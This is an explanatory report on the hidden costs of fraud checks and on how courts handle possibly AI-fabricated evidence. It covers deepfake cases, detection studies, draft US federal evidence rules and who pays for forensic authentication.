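Companies can lose accounts too. The European Commission found that banks often gave superficial reasons for refusing accounts to smaller payment firms, or opened accounts and later closed them. EU law at the time required banks to justify refusing an account but not closing one. A payment firm that loses its bank account may have to stop serving its own customers, most of whom the bank never assessed.

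Checks on insurance claims also take up honest customers' time. An insurer breaks even on a £20 video inspection of each £400 claim when 5% of claims are fake. But for every 1,000 claims, 950 honest customers would also have to take part. If each spends half an hour on the inspection and values that half hour at £7.50, they lose about £7,100 worth of time in total. Counting their time, the inspections are worthwhile only when nearly 7% of claims are fake. Many managers in Verisk's survey expected stricter demands for proof, which would take up more of customers' time.

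The UK government is trying to reduce friction in payments while giving banks more time to stop scams. Its consultation repeats an earlier review's finding that the authentication standards reduced fraud but caused "burdensome frictions". The government plans to replace the standards' detailed requirements with rules that focus on results. Banks could then use fewer checks on safe payments, though a bank worried about having to refund customers might keep most of them.

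### What $5.47 per dollar measures

Companies that sell fraud prevention often combine these costs into a single figure. *AI-assisted fraud costs US financial firms $5.47 per dollar lost* (Randall, 2026) reports that each dollar of fraud now costs US financial firms $5.47, up from $4.00 in 2021. The figure comes from a LexisNexis Risk Solutions survey of 319 fraud and risk professionals, 251 in the United States.

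Despite the headline, the $5.47 applies to fraud of every kind. Respondents estimated that criminals used AI in about 19% of US fraud losses. LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *Every Dollar Lost to Fraud Costs North America’s Financial Institutions $5* (2025) put the same figure at $5.75 a year earlier, based on 507 executives, so the cost has fallen by 5% and is not at a record. Because the samples are small and different people answer each year, the rise since 2021 and the latest fall are weak evidence about fraud itself.

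The $5.47 includes the lost dollar, so the additional cost is $4.47. In 2019, the figure for financial firms was $2.92, which covered the value of the transaction plus fees, interest, investigators' time, fines, legal bills and the cost of recovering money, according to Security Magazine's *Merchants Spend $3.13 for Every Dollar of Fraud*. An earlier version for merchants counted chargebacks, fees, interest and the replacement of goods, according to Security Magazine's *US Businesses Spend $2.66 to Combat Every Dollar of Fraud*. LexisNexis now also mentions damage to reputation, which is much harder to price. Some of the increase may come from including more kinds of cost.

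The ratio can also rise when a firm's total fraud costs fall. Suppose a bank loses $100 million to fraud and spends another $300 million dealing with it. Its cost per dollar lost is $4.00. If better software cuts losses to $70 million and other costs stay the same, the bank saves $30 million, but its cost per dollar lost rises to $5.29.

Multiplying a new fraud loss by 5.47 would not give its full cost, because a bank pays most of its fraud team whether or not one more customer loses money. The ratio also varies widely with the source of the estimate and the type of victim. The same calculation, applied to the Home Office estimates for England and Wales, gives a cost of about £8 for each pound businesses lost and about £1.30 for each pound individuals lost.

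LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which produced the *LexisNexis True Cost of Fraud Study 2026 North America* (2026), sells identity checks and fraud analytics. Its web page for the study recommends layered defences and more automation, then suggests products. The survey may still be accurate, but the company benefits if readers take a high ratio as a reason to spend more on prevention, even though much of the $4.47 may already be the cost of prevention and its aftermath.

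About 56% of the financial firms surveyed said that their fraud controls had made more customers leave. In LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *Retail and Ecommerce Companies Face More Than $5 in Costs* (2026), which covers 513 fraud and risk leaders in the US and Canada, 56% of US retailers said the same. These are shares of companies, so they don't show how many customers left or whether those customers were honest.

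### Has AI reduced false positives?

AI can also make checks more accurate. Older systems often apply fixed rules, such as flagging every purchase above a certain amount, while newer ones compare a payment with the customer's habits and the shop's record. If a newer system still caught 80 frauds in the opening example but stopped 2,500 honest payments instead of 5,000, frauds would make up 3.1% of the stopped payments, and the check would be clearly worthwhile.

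In Mastercard's *AI is helping banks save millions by transforming payment fraud prevention* (2026), 83% of 300 payments executives said that over the past year AI had significantly reduced false positives and the number of customers leaving. This is the most direct support for the claim that AI is already helping honest customers, but it is the opinion of executives who had often paid for an AI fraud system, gathered by a company that sells one.

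By contrast, false positives appear to have risen in Visa's survey of merchants. But merchants' use of several AI tools fell slightly over the same period, so the rise doesn't show that AI made false positives more common. Banks and shops also check the same purchase separately, so banks' checks could have improved while shops' did not.

Visa's survey casts some doubt on the idea that generative AI reduces false positives. Among large merchants outside the Merchant Risk Council, an industry association, 82% used or planned to use generative AI against fraud, compared with 32% of the association's members. Yet members reported lower false-positive rates, with 41% of them below 2%, while 44% of the large non-members were above 5%. Only 69 members took part, and the two groups differ in other ways. Members screen far more of their orders automatically, for instance, so well-run ordinary software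 may matter more than generative AI.

More accurate fraud checks may not help honest customers. A bank can use the added accuracy to stop fewer honest payments, or to catch more fraud while stopping as many honest payments as before. If the bank pays for refunds but its customers bear most of the harm from refused payments, it has a reason to prefer catching more fraud.

Banks could measure their false positives directly by letting through a small random sample of flagged payments and counting how many turn out to be honest. In the opening example, releasing one in every hundred flagged payments would let through about 50 payments, and on average fewer than one would be a fraud. At £500 a fraud, the test would cost the bank about £400.

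## Can courts tell fabricated evidence from genuine evidence?

Banks usually learn about the frauds they miss, because the customers who lost money complain. Courts have no such reliable feedback, because someone who loses a case over a genuine recording may claim it was forged, just as someone who loses over a forged one will.

Like fraud checks, courts can accept fakes (false negatives) or reject genuine exhibits (false positives). An exhibit is any document, recording or object that a party offers as evidence. The share of exhibits a court misjudges is:

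**error = (1 − q)(1 − a) + q·b**

Here *q* is the share of exhibits that are fake, *a* is the chance that the court believes a genuine exhibit, and *b* is the chance that it believes a fake. The first part of the formula covers genuine exhibits that the court rejects, and the second covers fakes that it accepts.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 exhibits are fake, and that a court believes 95% of the genuine ones and 60% of the fakes. It rejects 495 genuine exhibits and accepts 60 fakes, an error rate of 5.6%. Now suppose that news about deepfakes makes judges and jurors more suspicious of all exhibits, so that they believe only 90% of the genuine ones and 50% of the fakes. They catch ten more fakes but reject another 495 genuine exhibits, and the error rate rises to 10.4%.

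| Court | Genuine exhibits believed | Fakes believed | Error if 1% are fake | Error if 40% are fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 95% | 60% | 5.6% | 27% |
| Suspicious | 90% | 50% | 10.4% | 26% |
| Believes everything | 100% | 100% | 1% | 40% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With these invented figures, general suspicion reduces the number of errors only if more than a third of exhibits are fake. When 1% are fake, suspicion does more good than harm only if accepting a fake is at least about 50 times as bad as rejecting a genuine exhibit. It's hard to argue that accepting a fake is always that much worse, because the harm depends on who offers the exhibit. An innocent defendant can go to prison because jurors believe the prosecution's fake video or because they disbelieve the defence's genuine one.

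Nobody knows the true value of *q*. It is presumably much higher among exhibits that an opponent has specific reasons to doubt, so suspicion is more useful with those exhibits.

### Judging by eye and ear

Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) contains the abstract of the most direct test of *a* and *b*. Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to label 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text as authentic or AI-generated. Overall, participants did slightly, but statistically significantly, worse than chance. They were at chance on images and audio, and below it on video and text.

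If half the items in such a test are fake, people who score at chance believe fakes as often as genuine items, so their opinion doesn't help a court tell the two apart.

Participants were too ready to believe fake images and audio and to dismiss genuine video and text. A forger might therefore do better with a cloned voice than with a fake video, and someone caught on genuine video has a fair chance of persuading jurors to doubt it.

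Legal training didn't help, much as experience didn't help people in Milliman's test with photographs of damaged cars. Participants felt surest about the medium they judged worst. They became less confident after the task, but the drop had little to do with how well they had done. A confident juror may therefore sway the others without being more likely to be right.

These results are not error rates for courts. The participants knew that some items were fake, which probably made them more willing to reject genuine ones. There were also only 28 items, so however many people judged them, a few unusually convincing fakes or odd-looking genuine videos could push the average below chance.

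*The Deepfake Effect* (Kumar, Burtscher and Eckhardt, 2025), which reports preliminary results from a survey of 400 US voters, found that people often mistook authentic political clips for deepfakes.

Software has not solved the problem of detecting fabricated evidence. In its agenda book for May, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts evidence rules for US federal courts, reprinted a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. NewsGuard removed the watermarks from 20 videos made with OpenAI's Sora and showed them to three chatbots. Grok failed to recognise them as AI-generated 95% of the time, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78%. General chatbots are not specialist detectors, and newer models may do better. But IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself gave this warning about such evidence in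 October 2026.

If fakes were rare and courts ran even a fairly good detector on every exhibit, most of the exhibits it flagged would be genuine. Most of the payments that banks' checks flag are also legitimate.

### How a trial differs from a test

Courts have more to go on than people in an experiment, who see a clip and have to guess whether it is real. At a trial, somebody has to explain where the clip came from, the other side can question that person, and both sides can bring in phone records, other witnesses or the original device. *Deepest Fakes* (Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky, 2026) argues that this process could cope even with fakes that are identical to genuine recordings in every respect. The paper points out that courts have always heard witnesses who might be lying, and that a spoken lie also has no technical flaw for an expert to find.

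Cheng (2026), in *Deepfakes, Photographs, and Trust in Evidence*, reaches a similar conclusion by tying trust to how common fakes are. People accept banknotes without much thought because forgeries are rare, but they are wary of testimony in a lawsuit because lying is easy. These habits change with technology. A printed letterhead was harder to forge than a handwritten note until cheap colour printing reversed that. Cheng expects people to trust recordings less as fakes become common, without any need for new rules.

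The history of photographs in court supports part of this argument. Judges originally treated a photograph as an illustration of what a witness had seen, like a diagram, and it counted only if the witness vouched for it. Surveillance cameras made that approach unworkable because often nobody had seen the event. Courts began to accept footage if the party offering it could show the recording process was reliable. Cheng says that if convincing fakes become effortless to make, courts may again give a picture only as much weight as they give the person who vouches for it.

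Daniel Capra, the law professor who prepares the committee's proposals, objects that jurors could be fooled for a long time before their trust adjusts. He also points out that a general level of trust applies equally to genuine and fake videos. This is a serious weakness in the idea that courts can wait for habits to change. A fall in general trust reduces both *a* and *b*, and the table shows how much harm that does when fakes are rare. Courts therefore need information that distinguishes genuine evidence from fakes.

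Suppose examining where an exhibit came from clears 95% of genuine exhibits but only 20% of fakes. If 30% of seriously disputed exhibits are fake, a court that believes them all will be wrong about 30% of them, and the examination cuts that error rate to 9.5%. If the court instead examined every exhibit, and only 1% were fake, its error rate would rise from 1% to about 5%.

A good examination usually covers more than the file. Lars Daniel, a digital forensics expert whose Forbes article the committee also reprinted, recommends examining the phone or computer. A genuine photo normally sits among thousands of others, with matching dates, locations and file names. If a screenshot shows a threatening message but the phone's message database has no such entry, someone probably fabricated the screenshot. This method can miss a fake, because a person can photograph an AI image on a monitor, and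 the phone will store the result as a real photo.

A witness who recognises a face or voice offers much weaker protection. In the committee's papers, Capra discusses *Burnley v. Valentin*, a 2026 dispute in Virginia over a recorded phone call. The defendant said the recording was a deepfake. The court held a hearing and accepted the recording after someone who knew the defendant's voice testified. The recording may well have been genuine, but a good voice clone would have passed the same test.

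Neither Cheng nor Diamantis and colleagues test their argument by experiment. It is plausible that trials distinguish genuine exhibits from fabricated ones better than isolated viewers do, but how much better is unknown.

### What 15 out of 931 judges can tell us

In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, asked federal trial judges whether anyone had challenged an image, video or audio recording in their court as a deepfake. Of the 931 judges who replied (45% of those asked), 15 said yes, according to the committee's agenda book. Ten had seen one challenge, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four. In total, they saw 24 to 28 challenges in 2024 and 2025, or roughly one for every 70 years of work by the judges who replied.

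Most of the challenges arose in civil cases. Of the 13 district and magistrate judges who had seen a challenge, nine had seen them only in civil cases, two only in criminal cases and two in both.

The researchers could trace only four of the cases, and these show that the cases were counted loosely. In one, the expert report supporting the challenge arrived too late. Another concerned a zoomed-in clip of footage that the court had already admitted, which is not really a deepfake. The records the researchers cite for these two cases date from 2023 and 2022, before the period the survey asked about. In the third case, an informant had given the government false evidence. In the fourth, the court file contains no record of a dispute.

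The survey's main limitation is that it counts accusations rather than fakes. It includes genuine exhibits that somebody challenged and leaves out fakes that nobody noticed, which are the most likely to cause wrong decisions. It also leaves out forged documents and text messages, disputes that ended before a judge heard about them, and all state courts. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee, thinks the problem may appear more often in state courts, for example in family cases.

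Judges who had seen a deepfake challenge may also have been more likely to reply, which would make such challenges look more common than they are.

Still, even if ten fakes had gone unnoticed for every reported challenge, a federal judge would encounter one only about every seven years. The number ten is arbitrary, and the survey provides no basis for choosing a better one.

### Fakes that came to light

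*Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute in California, is one of the first known cases in which a judge caught a deepfake offered as real testimony. Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts* reports that the plaintiffs had no lawyer and were asking the judge to rule for them without a trial. Their evidence included two videos of a woman supporting their account.

Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that the woman spoke in a monotone, that her face barely moved and that her mouth didn't match her words. According to EDRM, which publishes guidance on electronic evidence, the judge suspected nine exhibits in all. Another video, which appeared to be genuine, showed the same woman, so the judge could compare her accent, gestures and way of speaking. A supposed doorbell-camera picture showed a man in colour against a black-and-white background.

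According to eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025), another clue was in the file data, which listed an iPhone 6 Plus as the source of one video. The plaintiffs' explanation depended on Apple's AI features, which require an iPhone 15 Pro or later.

Kolakowski ordered the plaintiffs to explain themselves and, in September 2025, dismissed their whole case as punishment. In November, she refused to reconsider, according to TechSpot's *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony*.

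This was the right result, but the fakes were poor. Capra called the evidence "one of the worst deepfakes ever". Kolakowski was still suspicious of other exhibits and wrote that she lacked the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to examine them. The fakes that courts catch are likely to be worse than the ones they miss, so cases like this probably make judges look better at detecting fakes than they are.

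In Texas, an informant gave the US government false audiovisual evidence that led to the indictment of an innocent person. Prosecutors later dropped the case without giving a reason in the court file. The informant pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice, and the full story emerged only at sentencing in January 2026. In its account of the case, the Federal Judicial Center doesn't say whether the informant used AI, so the case shows the harm a fabricated recording can do, but not that AI has caused such harm.

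The Texas case also shows that the safeguards of a trial don't cover indictment, which comes before the defence has had a chance to challenge the evidence. Emergency hearings can have the same weakness. Judge Scott Schlegel of a Louisiana appeals court told NBC News that his wife could easily clone his voice, make a threatening message and take it to a courthouse, where a judge would sign the restraining order "every single time". The fake in his hypothetical example wouldn't need to be especially good, because the person whose voice it imitates may not be in the room to deny it.

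### Genuine exhibits that someone calls fake

Convincing fakes also help people who want to discredit genuine evidence. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage the liar's dividend. Suppose a genuine recording is the main evidence in a $100,000 claim. If the defendant calls it a deepfake, which costs nothing, and this lowers the chance that the jury believes the recording from 95% to 90%, the defendant saves $5,000 on average.

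The tactic of dismissing genuine evidence as fake is older than today's AI tools. In 2021 a federal court in New York overturned a judgment for the defendant in *Lee v. City of Troy* because the defence lawyer had told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". This is a documented case of the liar's dividend affecting a trial, although the court corrected it.

Courts have rejected several recent claims of fabrication that had little or no support. In *State v. Amyda*, an Iowa man accused of sexual abuse argued that a video of the act might be a deepfake. In 2026, an appeals court upheld the use of the video because he had offered no evidence of fabrication and nothing in the video suggested it. He had still been able to make that argument to the jury.

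A weak accusation of fabrication can fail and still take up a good deal of other people's time. In *DeMissie v. Ford*, a man suing a Las Vegas casino said that someone had inserted words he never spoke into police and surveillance footage, and he pointed to a 2.44-second jolt in one video. The claim failed, but only after the police supplied a sworn statement, the casino's owner supplied a forensic report and the judge watched the footage privately.

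In the Federal Judicial Center's survey, 82% of judges who had never faced a deepfake challenge said they would want some initial reason or evidence before looking into one. Of the 17 judges counted as having faced one, only eight had required this. The 17 include two judges who skipped the question about whether they had seen a challenge.

New York's highest court took the risk of fakes more seriously in *Matter of M.S.*, a family case it decided four to three in February 2026. The case concerned videos that appeared to show an adult sexually abusing a child. The majority held that nobody had properly authenticated the videos, which means showing that they were what the party offering them claimed. It noted that a person who had held the videos was good with technology. It also gave little weight to the room and furniture matching the real home, since forgers often start from real footage.

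The dissenting judges replied that there was no evidence of fabrication. The ruling doesn't settle whether the videos were real, so it's unclear whether the court excluded direct evidence of child abuse or prevented a false finding against the adult. The majority's point about furniture is sound, because a matching room does little to distinguish real videos from altered ones. But being good with technology is also weak evidence of forgery, because many innocent people are good with it.

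The courts in Iowa and New York both faced a possible deepfake with no direct evidence of fabrication, and they reached opposite results. Whether a court believes a genuine video may therefore depend partly on the state where the case is heard.

### Are wrongful decisions becoming more common?

No one has measured a rise in wrongful decisions caused by AI fakes. Furman (2026) wrote in the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that there were few examples of courts having to deal with possible deepfakes. His committee therefore decided for now not to propose its draft Rule 901(c), which would make judges examine an exhibit more strictly after a credible challenge.

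Capra's memo for the committee describes seven recent cases involving deepfake claims. A court found deepfakes in only one, *Mendones*, and caught them before they could affect the result. In another, a man sued the city of Philadelphia, claiming that prosecutors had convicted him with altered body-camera footage. The court disposed of his claims on procedural grounds without deciding whether the footage was real.

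The lack of known cases is weak evidence that courts are getting decisions right, because a successful forgery leaves a court record that looks like any other. Successful fake insurance claims are hard to count for the same reason. Erica Yew, a California judge, told NBC News that she knew of no central place where courts could report deepfakes, and that she thought fake or altered evidence was much more common than public reports suggest. A member of Furman's committee took the opposite view, arguing that offering fake evidence is a crime and that this remains a strong deterrent.

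Detecting a rise would also require knowing how many decisions rested on forged evidence before AI made forgery cheap, and the committee's papers don't include that figure. Wrongly rejected exhibits are just as hard to count. Juries don't usually give reasons, so a party may never learn that it lost because the jury disbelieved its genuine recording.

More data may come from a survey of administrative law judges, who work outside the ordinary courts and decide disputes with government agencies, including claims for disability benefits. The US Justice Department was preparing the survey in May 2026. Many claimants have no lawyer, and a forged medical report could decide a claim. The department told Furman's committee that the survey would cover a broad range of evidence, so it could pick up forged documents that the survey of federal trial judges left out.

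## Who has to pay to prove that evidence is real?

When two parties disagree about whether a recording is genuine, the one with the burden of proof loses the point if neither side produces evidence, so that party has to pay for an expert to examine the recording. If the law presumes that recordings are genuine, the party who doubts the recording has to pay. Without that presumption, the party offering it does.

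The choice matters most when fakes are rare. In the earlier example, 100 of 10,000 exhibits are fake. If an expert charges $8,000 to examine each exhibit, making every party prove its exhibits would cost $80 million, or $800,000 per fake, even if the experts caught every fake. If the court instead asks for proof only when the other side has a specific reason for doubt, and this happens with 400 exhibits, including 60 of the fakes, the cost falls to $3.2 million, or about $53,000 per fake, but 40 fakes go unexamined.

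### What federal courts ask for

To authenticate an exhibit under Federal Rule of Evidence 901(a), a party needs only enough evidence to support a finding that the exhibit is what the party says it is. A judge can admit a recording without believing it is genuine, as long as a reasonable juror could believe it. Testimony from a witness who knows the speaker's voice is usually enough, so putting a recording before a jury costs very little. The other side can still tell the jurors that the recording is fake, and the party offering it may then want to hire an expert.

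The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has drafted an addition, Rule 901(c), for exhibits that someone says are the work of generative AI. Furman set out its two steps in the committee's May 2026 report:

1. The challenger must present evidence sufficient to support a finding that generative AI fabricated the exhibit, in whole or in part.
2. If the challenger does so, the party offering the exhibit must show the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

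Suppose a judge thinks that a disputed recording has a 40% chance of being genuine but accepts that a reasonable juror could believe it. Under Rule 901(a), the jury would hear the recording, but under the draft the judge would exclude it once the challenger had produced enough evidence of fabrication. According to the draft's explanatory note, testimony from a witness who recognises the voice won't ordinarily meet the higher standard, because a good fake could fool the witness too. The party offering the recording might therefore need a forensic examination.

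Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, and Maura Grossman, a law professor, had proposed a different test for exhibits that have been credibly challenged. As NAPCO's *The End of Reality?* (2025) describes it, the party offering the exhibit would have to show that its value as evidence outweighs the unfair harm it might do to the other side. The judge would weigh the exhibit's importance as well as its authenticity, so a crucial but doubtful recording might have a better chance of being admitted.

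What the committee's draft would cost each side depends on what counts as enough evidence of fabrication. According to Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026), Capra has suggested a list of eight kinds of evidence, including missing or odd metadata (the date, device and other details stored with a file), inconsistent timestamps and the absence of the original file. Brinsa points out that a person could see or hear at most two of the eight in the exhibit itself.

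This is hard on the challenger, who often has only a copy while the other side has the original device. In *United States v. Martinez*, a defendant who said that wiretap recordings were fabricated asked to inspect the equipment that captured them. The court refused, partly because he could make his argument to the jury. Capra called this "less than ideal" because a rule like 901(c) is meant to keep unsupported claims away from jurors. But if courts demand evidence of fabrication without letting challengers inspect the original, some people with well-founded suspicions will be unable to support them.

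### When everyone agrees that AI produced the evidence

The committee has a separate draft, Rule 707, for evidence that a party openly presents as the output of AI. Thomson Reuters calls this "acknowledged" AI evidence and gives the example of a video reconstructing an accident. Nobody disputes that AI produced this evidence, so the question is whether the system is reliable.

An expert witness has to show that her methods are sound. A party might avoid that requirement by having a technician run a facial recognition program and read out the match, even if the technician doesn't know how the program works. Draft Rule 707 would make the party prove that the program used sufficient data and reliable methods, and applied them reliably to the case. The May 2026 version would ordinarily require the party to provide an expert to prove this, and the party would also have to give the other side notice.

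Rule 707 therefore places the cost on the party offering the evidence from the start, whereas Rule 901(c) would do so only after a supported challenge. Both rules could apply in the same case. If a challenger wanted to show jurors a deepfake detector's score without calling an expert, Rule 707 would probably apply, because the score is itself AI output. That would be a sensible precaution, because a score such as "86% likely fake" often doesn't account for innocent causes like file compression, according to an article that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules reprinted in its May papers.

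Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ) represents corporate defendants and their lawyers. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, LCJ also asks how the other side can test AI output at trial if there is no expert to cross-examine.

### How Iowa and Canada handle challenges

State courts have their own evidence rules. In 2026 the Iowa Supreme Court applied Iowa's rules to a deepfake claim in *State v. Amyda* and upheld the trial judge's decision to let jurors see a video of sexual abuse. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) reports that someone had sent the video to the victim, who had been asleep during the abuse. She recognised her bedroom, her clothes and the tattoo on the defendant's hand. Police never found the device that recorded the video and could not trace the file's history.

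Under Iowa's rules, the victim's account was enough to authenticate the video. A copy is generally as admissible as the original unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity, and the defence had offered only well-known examples of what deepfake software can do. Neither the victim nor the state had to pay for an expert.

The draft federal rule might have made the same case more expensive. The missing device and the gap in the file's history resemble items on Capra's list. If a judge had found them sufficient to trigger the rule, prosecutors would have had to show that the video was more likely than not genuine, and the woman's recognition of the scene might not have been enough. Prosecutors might still have succeeded, because few people could have faked such specific details, but they would probably have wanted an expert.

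Canada has chosen guidance instead of a new rule. The Canadian Judicial Council, made up of the country's senior judges, has given judges non-binding advice on how to apply existing law to possible fakes, according to Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*. The council says judges should neither accept a claim of fabrication merely because the technology exists nor dismiss it without consideration, and should decide based on the other evidence.

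The guidance cites *R. v. Medow*, in which an Ontario court rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage. The digital forensics researcher Hany Farid had warned in Axios' *Courts aren't ready for AI-generated evidence* (2025) that such claims could gain acceptance where people distrust the police.

Iowa and Canada expect a challenger to offer more than suspicion, much like the first step of draft federal Rule 901(c). The draft's main change would be to raise the standard of proof when the challenger has good evidence, which neither Iowa nor Canada clearly does.

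### Should federal courts wait?

In May 2026, the committee put off a deepfake rule because it had seen so few real cases, and planned to consult technical experts in the autumn. It also postponed Rule 707, a delay that Overley (2026) called dramatic in *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*.

The experts met the committee in Boston on 15 October. According to Brinsa, Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, told the meeting she did not believe there would ever be a scientific method for detecting AI images. She added that each company has its own watermarking system, so there is no universal way to check a file. Devin Norder, a product director at Meta, said that people cannot tell the output of recent models from authentic material. The panel also included a forensic expert witness, a representative of the federal defender system, and Farid.

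These warnings haven't led to a rule. The committee had not approved the 901(c) draft when Brinsa wrote on 20 October, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider AI project. The article cites concerns about burdens on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. The committee's parent body next meets on 5 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Judicial Committee Schedules Another Meeting on Evidence Rules*.

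The best argument for waiting to adopt a new rule is that courts already dismiss unsupported challenges, as one did in Iowa, while a new rule could give lawyers another procedure to fight over. Existing penalties may also deter forgers. The National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts* found no confirmed case of a lawyer knowingly submitting AI-generated evidence, though it would have missed any undetected forgery.

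It is largely unclear from the few cases so far how courts would handle a well-supported challenge. Capra argues that Rule 901(a) is too weak for that situation. The judge would have to admit the exhibit if a reasonable juror might believe it, even if the challenger presented strong evidence of fabrication. Grimm told Law360 that some change is necessary (*Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*).

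Furman's committee hopes to keep a finished draft ready in case it needs one. That would save drafting time, but the draft would still have to go through consultation. A modest amendment to another rule went out for public comment in the second half of 2025 and still had several stages to go when the committee recommended final approval in May 2026. If convincing fakes suddenly became common, courts would probably have to handle them under the existing rules for at least a year or two.

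### What a challenge does to a $20,000 claim

Most civil cases settle before trial, so a challenge can change who pays even if no judge ever rules on it. Suppose a claimant is suing for $20,000 and has a 70% chance of winning, mainly because of a genuine recording. Leaving other legal costs aside:

**value to the claimant = chance of winning × amount claimed − cost of authentication**

A claim with a 70% chance of winning is worth $14,000 if the defendant doesn't challenge the claimant's recording. If the defendant calls the recording a deepfake and the claimant has to spend $8,000 on an expert to keep the same chance, the claim is worth only $6,000.

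A trial would still cost the defendant $14,000 on average. Any settlement between $6,000 and $14,000 therefore leaves both sides better off than a trial. If they settle at the midpoint, the claimant gets $10,000 and the accusation has saved the defendant $4,000, although nobody has examined the recording.

The claimant could also go to trial without an expert. If that cut the chance of winning to 20%, the $20,000 claim would be worth $4,000, so paying for the expert would be the better choice. But the expert adds 50 percentage points to the chance of winning, which justifies the $8,000 fee only if the claim is for at least $16,000. Someone with a $10,000 claim would do better to skip the expert and accept that the claim has fallen in value from $7,000 to $2,000. In a $1 million case, the fee would be less than 1% of the claim.

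Forgers can also exploit the cost of exposing a fake. Suppose a claimant with a weak $15,000 claim makes a fake recording that raises the chance of winning from 10% to 50%. Exposing the fake would save the defendant $6,000 on average. If that takes an $8,000 expert, the defendant does better to leave the recording unchallenged and settle for up to $7,500, five times what the claim was worth without it. Grimm says in Everlaw's *A Conversation About Generative AI and Access to Justice* that an app can clone a voice from a minute of speech for about five dollars.

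The first step of Rule 901(c) would discourage bluffing. If gathering evidence of fabrication cost $5,000, a defendant would no longer gain by challenging a genuine recording to save $4,000. The same cost would also make it harder for a defendant to challenge a recording that really was fake.

### Who can't afford an expert

The $8,000 expert fee in the example may be low. Rebecca Delfino, a law professor at Loyola Law School in Los Angeles, writes in *Deepfake Evidence Battles May Exacerbate Justice Inequities* (2025) that an expert can cost tens of thousands of dollars. She doesn't give an average, and an expert would presumably charge less for a simple check of one phone than for a contested trial. Still, if the fee were above $14,000, the example claim wouldn't be worth pursuing with an expert.

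A party that pays experts to prove evidence is real usually can't recover the money, even if it wins. In the United States, each side normally pays its own costs. The Supreme Court ruled in *Crawford Fitting Co. v. J.T. Gibbons, Inc.* (1987) that a winner can recover only small attendance and travel payments for its experts unless Congress has allowed more. Delfino adds that lawyers who take cases for a share of the winnings generally don't cover forensic testing, and that no government programme subsidises it in civil cases.

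Criminal defendants may be unable to afford to prove that evidence is real. In 2021, Pennsylvania prosecutors accused Raffaela Spone of making manipulated videos to harass her daughter's cheerleading rivals. She denied it but could not afford a forensic examination. After the case attracted press attention, a private firm examined the files for free, and prosecutors later admitted that they could not prove the videos were fake. Most defendants can't count on such publicity.

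Wealthy parties can raise the same doubts more easily. In *Huang v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a death, lawyers for Elon Musk suggested in 2023 that recordings might be deepfakes. The case settled just before trial, though Delfino's account does not show that the deepfake argument affected the settlement.

People without lawyers have the most difficulty. Grimm says that about one third of people in family cases have none, though he said this in an interview with a company that sells legal software, so the figure is only a rough guide. A parent in a custody dispute might have to respond on the spot to a message on the other parent's phone. Under Rule 901(c), that parent would also have to know what evidence to gather and that they had to give notice before trial. The rule is federal, so it would affect family cases in state courts only if the states adopted something similar.

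### Moving the cost to someone else

Courts could change the settlement figures by changing who pays the expert. The table uses the same $20,000 claim and assumes a single $8,000 examination, except in the last row.

| Arrangement | Claimant's average cost | Value of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant pays | $8,000 | $6,000 |
| Both sides split the cost of a court's expert | $4,000 | $10,000 |
| Loser of the authenticity dispute pays, and the claimant has a 90% chance of winning it | $800 | $13,200 |
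| Party alleging fabrication pays | $0 | $14,000 |
| A reliable record of the file's origin cuts the cost to $500 | $500 | $13,500 |

Making the loser pay (fee-shifting) nearly restores the claim's value, but only for a claimant who can pay $8,000 up front. A claimant who can't will still have to settle for a low amount. Fee-shifting also gives both sides a reason to drop arguments they expect to lose. Civil courts in Canada and England already make the loser pay part of the winner's costs in most larger cases.

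Federal judges can appoint a neutral expert under Rule 706. One expert is cheaper than one for each side, and jurors may trust someone whom neither side chose. Delfino says that the parties typically split the bill and that financial hardship rarely excuses anyone from paying. In the example, a defendant would have to spend $4,000 to carry through a bluff, which removes most of the temptation but does not help a claimant who has no money.

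Delfino proposes that a party who introduces a deepfake, or says that an exhibit is one, should normally pay the initial cost of examining it. A judge could move that cost to the other side, or have the court pay for a neutral expert, if the party was short of money and had made the claim in good faith. The proposal would work well against parties who call an exhibit fake as a bluff. But nobody knows whether an exhibit is a deepfake until someone has examined it, so the party who questions it would usually pay at the start. Much would depend on how readily judges granted the exception and whether courts had the funds to pay for experts. The California judge who caught the fakes in *Mendones* could not afford to examine the other suspicious exhibits.

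### Can a photograph carry its own proof?

A cheaper way to check evidence would reduce the problem, whoever had to pay. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google and OpenAI, has developed a standard for recording where a file came from. A compatible camera calculates a digital fingerprint of each picture, adds details such as the time and the device, and signs the record with a secret key. If someone later changes the picture, the fingerprint no longer matches. Compatible editing software can add its own signed entries to show what changed. Bloomberg Law's *Video Depositions in the AI Age Is Treacherous for Testimonies* describes these records as a way for honest people to verify video.

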